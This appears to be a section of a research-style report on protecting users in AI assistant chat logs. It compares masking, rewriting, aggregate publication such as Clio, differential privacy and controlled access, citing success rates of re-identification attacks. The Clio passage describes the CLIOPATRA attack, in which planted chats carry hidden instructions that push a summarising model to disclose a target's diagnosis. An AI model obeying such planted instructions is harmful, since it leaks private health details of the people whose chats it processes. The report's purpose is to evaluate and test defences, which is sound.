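Removing lasting user IDs and recording only the week of each chat makes logs much less useful to researchers. Microsoft's team could not have followed Copilot users over time without a lasting ID, and weekly times would hide when in the day people use an assistant. These measures protect users less if the log includes text, because Pham and colleagues were able to partly regroup chats by author from the text alone.

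### Masking names and other details

Detectors such as Presidio replace names, places, dates and similar items with placeholders, which stops anyone from simply searching a log for a name. Wen and Li tested what remains, using 143 of their synthetic interviews, each of which at least one model had already traced to the right person. They measured the average success of 12 model set-ups, most of them with web search:

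| Protection | Characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages likely to help attackers | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After anonymisation with Presidio, the best model, Kimi K3, still named 85.3% of the people. The paper gives the same figure for the share identified by at least one model. That combined share is probably higher, unless Kimi K3 identified everyone the other models did.

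Presidio has so little effect because the clues that help identify users are mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a period of years. OpenAI says its Privacy Filter has limits, such as missing uncommon identifiers, but these concern details the filter is meant to catch. Fixing those limits would still leave the ordinary phrases in place. Wen and Li did not test Privacy Filter.

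Wen and Li trained a small open model on records of earlier attacks to find the passages that help attackers. The approach is promising, but they tested it only on the same kind of interview and against the same attacking models. Adding false details worked about as well on average, but it requires a list of true facts about each person, and several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful for research and could lead an attacker to an innocent person.

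A different kind of protection is to instruct the attacking model not to identify anyone. This lowered average success to 21.6%, but 37% of the responses that withheld a name came from runs in which the model had already retrieved it. Ko and colleagues also found that a privacy instruction suppressed identification in their benchmark, though the models also performed somewhat worse on the task. An attacker who runs an open model can leave the instruction out.

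### Rewriting the text

Pham and colleagues tested three defences for people who send anonymous prompts through a relay service. StyleRemix rewrote every message in a formal style. A scrubber from the relay service OpenAnonymity replaced names with placeholders and removed signatures, emoji and unusual capitals. The third defence added a message designed to make the provider's embedding model represent the chat as being about another topic. None of them substantially lowered the share of known users whom the provider could link to their accounts.

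One correct link is enough to identify someone, so a defence that protects most of their chats can still fail. If an attack has an independent 10% chance of linking each of a person's 20 anonymous chats, it has an 88% chance of identifying them. Halving the success rate per chat only reduces that to 64%. To reduce it to 10%, a defence would have to cut the success rate per chat to about 0.5%, which means it must work on nearly every chat.

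The first two defences also leave the subject of a chat intact. A letter about string lessons keeps its topic even when it is formal and unsigned, and embeddings respond strongly to topic. The added message did the most to disrupt attempts to group chats by author, a test in which every chat affects the score. But a provider that expected such messages could look for and delete them.

Rewriting has done better against attackers who search the web. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested several methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a search attack had already linked to one person or a small group. In one method, published by Staab and colleagues in 2025, a model guesses eight traits from the text, such as age, occupation and location, rewrites the text to hide them, and repeats this until it can no longer guess them.

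Li and colleagues' own method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to find other details that could identify the speaker. It then rewrites the text in the same way, marks the passages that changed, and tries several replacements for them. It chooses among them mainly by how little they reveal, then by how much useful content they keep.

The table shows how many speakers three attacking models still identified. The last column shows the share of 4,758 combinations of facts about the speakers' backgrounds and views that another model could still recover.

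| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with an open model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The detailed instructions probably did worse than the short ones because they also told the model what to preserve. AURA protected privacy better mainly because it searched for a wider range of identifying details. When Li and colleagues limited it to the same eight traits and model as the older method, attackers identified 8 to 14 people, about as many as with that method. The sample of 53 speakers is also small. Even if a method left 5% of speakers identifiable, an attacker would identify nobody in a sample of that size about 7% of the time.

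These results are consistent with Pham and colleagues' because the attackers differ. A search agent has only one interview to work with and must find a detail specific enough to look up, while a provider that already has someone's old chats only needs to notice that a new message resembles them, and every message gives it another chance to identify the person. Li and colleagues did not test AURA against that kind of attacker.

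### Publishing only aggregates

A company can also publish statistics and descriptions of groups instead of chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this with a system now called Anthropic Insights:

1. A model answers a question about each chat, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. The violin teacher's chat might become "write a letter to pupils' parents".
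2. The system converts these answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

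The process leaves no traces for an attacker to match, and it cost an estimated $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the answers from the first step and none of the cluster descriptions. A model made these judgements, and it accepted details that narrowed someone down to a few thousand people. It judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had created the private examples by inserting invented details into descriptions. The test did not include an attacker trying to cause a leak.

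Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) designed such an attack in *CLIOPATRA*. If the minimum cluster size is 50, an attacker who knows a target's age, gender and one symptom can submit 49 chats that mention those facts and contain hidden instructions to reveal the diagnosis. If the target's chat is grouped with them, the cluster reaches 50, and its published description may include the target's disease.

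They ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with 100 invented medical chats as targets and 1,000 WildChat conversations as background. With Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 34–39% of targets, against 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts. A cautious version, which answered only when a published description revealed the disease, recovered it for 17% and was always right. (The paper's headline figure of 65% is for Qwen models.)

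Larger datasets gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version recovered the disease from 26% of target chats in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. These tests left out Clio's final check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested such checks separately and report that the checks missed major leaks.

Random sampling would make the attack much harder in practice. If a study used one in 1,000 conversations, the target's chat would have a 0.1% chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users reportedly already send millions of conversations. That volume would get enough planted chats into the sample, but an attack on one chosen chat would still almost always fail because the sample would rarely include that chat.

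In 2026 Anthropic commissioned a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the cluster descriptions in three studies. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could not identify any user, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users per cluster.

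The team started from published material, so its failure is good evidence about people who only read the descriptions, but little evidence about people who plant chats. Anthropic considers planting chats impractical, partly because it announces a study's sampling period only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues object that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design in advance.

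### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can affect a result. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one unit and any set of possible results *S*,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The unit can be a message, a sequence of fixed length or everything one person wrote. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding the violin teacher's letter makes no result more than about 7.4 times as likely. If an attacker thought there was a 1% chance that the company used her letter, seeing the result could raise this to at most 7%. An initial 50% could rise to at most 88%, or to 52.5% with ε = 0.1.

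The limit holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever other records the dataset contains, so planting 49 chats would not get around it. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an alternative to Clio that applies differential privacy both to group the chats and to choose the keywords that describe each group. Google has since applied the system to real users' requests for images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) notes that the protection does not depend on a model removing every private detail. It also reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a method without the guarantee. Rare topics tend to disappear, however, because a keyword from a few chats does not stand out from the added noise.

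The choice of unit matters as much as ε. If a guarantee of ε = 2 covers one chat at a time, a person with several chats gets the sum. The table shows how many people's chats a test could detect in the training data if it wrongly flagged 1% of people whose chats the company had not used:

| Chats from one person | Combined ε | Most that the test could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
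| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 300 | 600 | Practically 100% |

The last row means that the guarantee no longer rules out a leak of the violin teacher's 300 chats, not that a model would leak them. To protect her as a person, the company has to treat all her chats as one unit. It would normally limit how many it uses and add enough noise to hide them all. It would also need a persistent code in the training set to know which chats are hers.

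Protecting text one word at a time can make it unusable without preventing re-identification. DP-MLM replaces each word with a partly random choice, and a lower ε means more randomness. Pham and colleagues used ε = 100 per word, which adds up to 4,500 for a WildChat conversation of median length. Most of the coding chats became unusable, yet the provider could still link about 40–50% of the known users to their accounts. In Li and colleagues' test, ε = 10 per word stopped every identification but also destroyed all the information they were trying to keep.

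### Language models trained this way

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy throughout. At each step, the training program calculates how each of about 518,000 examples would change the weights and limits the size of each change. It then averages the changes and adds random noise.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit, so the guarantee does not fully cover a long document or everything its author wrote. The data came from sources such as websites, code and scientific articles, not users' chats.

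The researchers ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages and found no case in which VaultGemma reproduced the text, even approximately. Google's earlier Gemma models all reproduced some text. But VaultGemma performed much worse than the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and was closer to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
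|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy of statements on science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods, so privacy does not account for the whole gap.

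A company could instead use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data unprotected. It might still be enough for assistant logs if the company uses chats only for fine-tuning and protects all of each user's chats as a unit.

### Synthetic chats and controlled access

A company might release synthetic chats instead of real ones. How well this protects users depends on the data given to the model that writes the chats. Wen and Li's synthetic interviews show the risk, because a model wrote them from facts about real people. About 31% of those facts appeared openly in the interviews and another 22% indirectly, and the best attackers named nearly half the people.

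If a company trains a model with differential privacy and uses it to write synthetic chats, those chats have the same privacy guarantee, however many the model produces. The guarantee covers only the unit chosen for training, such as a single chat or all of one user's chats. The synthetic chats would probably reflect common uses well and rare ones badly, so they would be of little help to someone studying how Icelandic speakers use an assistant.

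Under controlled access, the company keeps the log and outside researchers send the company their questions. Anthropic (2026) tried this with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each team received cluster descriptions and counts based on about 250,000 conversations, but no chats. A curious colleague or stranger therefore had no traces to search. Anthropic also published the results, so the descriptions still had to be safe for anyone to read.

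The researchers could not check the descriptions against the conversations behind them. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic also found that the process was slow and took a lot of staff time, which will make it hard to offer to many more researchers.

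### Testing a log before release

A provider can run most of these attacks on its own log before anyone else sees it. A reasonable test has five steps:

1. **Choose the attackers.** They might include a colleague who remembers three afternoons, an employer with network records, a tracking company with exact times and a stranger with a search agent. The draft guidelines of the EDPB (2026) allow a company either to assess what each recipient could do or to use a simpler, stricter test that ignores those differences. Sidley suggests starting with the simpler test and then asking whether anyone is reasonably likely to use the attacks it reveals. If the company plans to publish the log, it should consider all of these attackers.
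2. **Measure unicity by user.** The tester follows the procedure described earlier, drawing users first and using facts that each attacker could plausibly know, then repeats the measurement with some wrong facts and with facts from a different month.
3. **Extrapolate to the population.** The provider can usually check whether a trace that is unique in a sample is also unique among all its users. An outside tester can fit the two-parameter model described earlier, but a small sample gives only a rough forecast.
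4. **Run a text attack with known answers.** Staff or other volunteers can add their own chats to a test copy. Several current models then try to name them through web search and to link them to older chats by the same people. The tester should count wrong names as well as right ones, and repeat the attack after masking or rewriting. If the company plans to publish only cluster descriptions, the test should include planted chats.
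5. **Report the results for the worst-off users.** An average success rate of 1% among 100,000 users means 1,000 correct matches. If 300 of those matches are among the 500 users who write in Icelandic, the rate for that group is 60%, and the violin teacher is more likely to be found than not.
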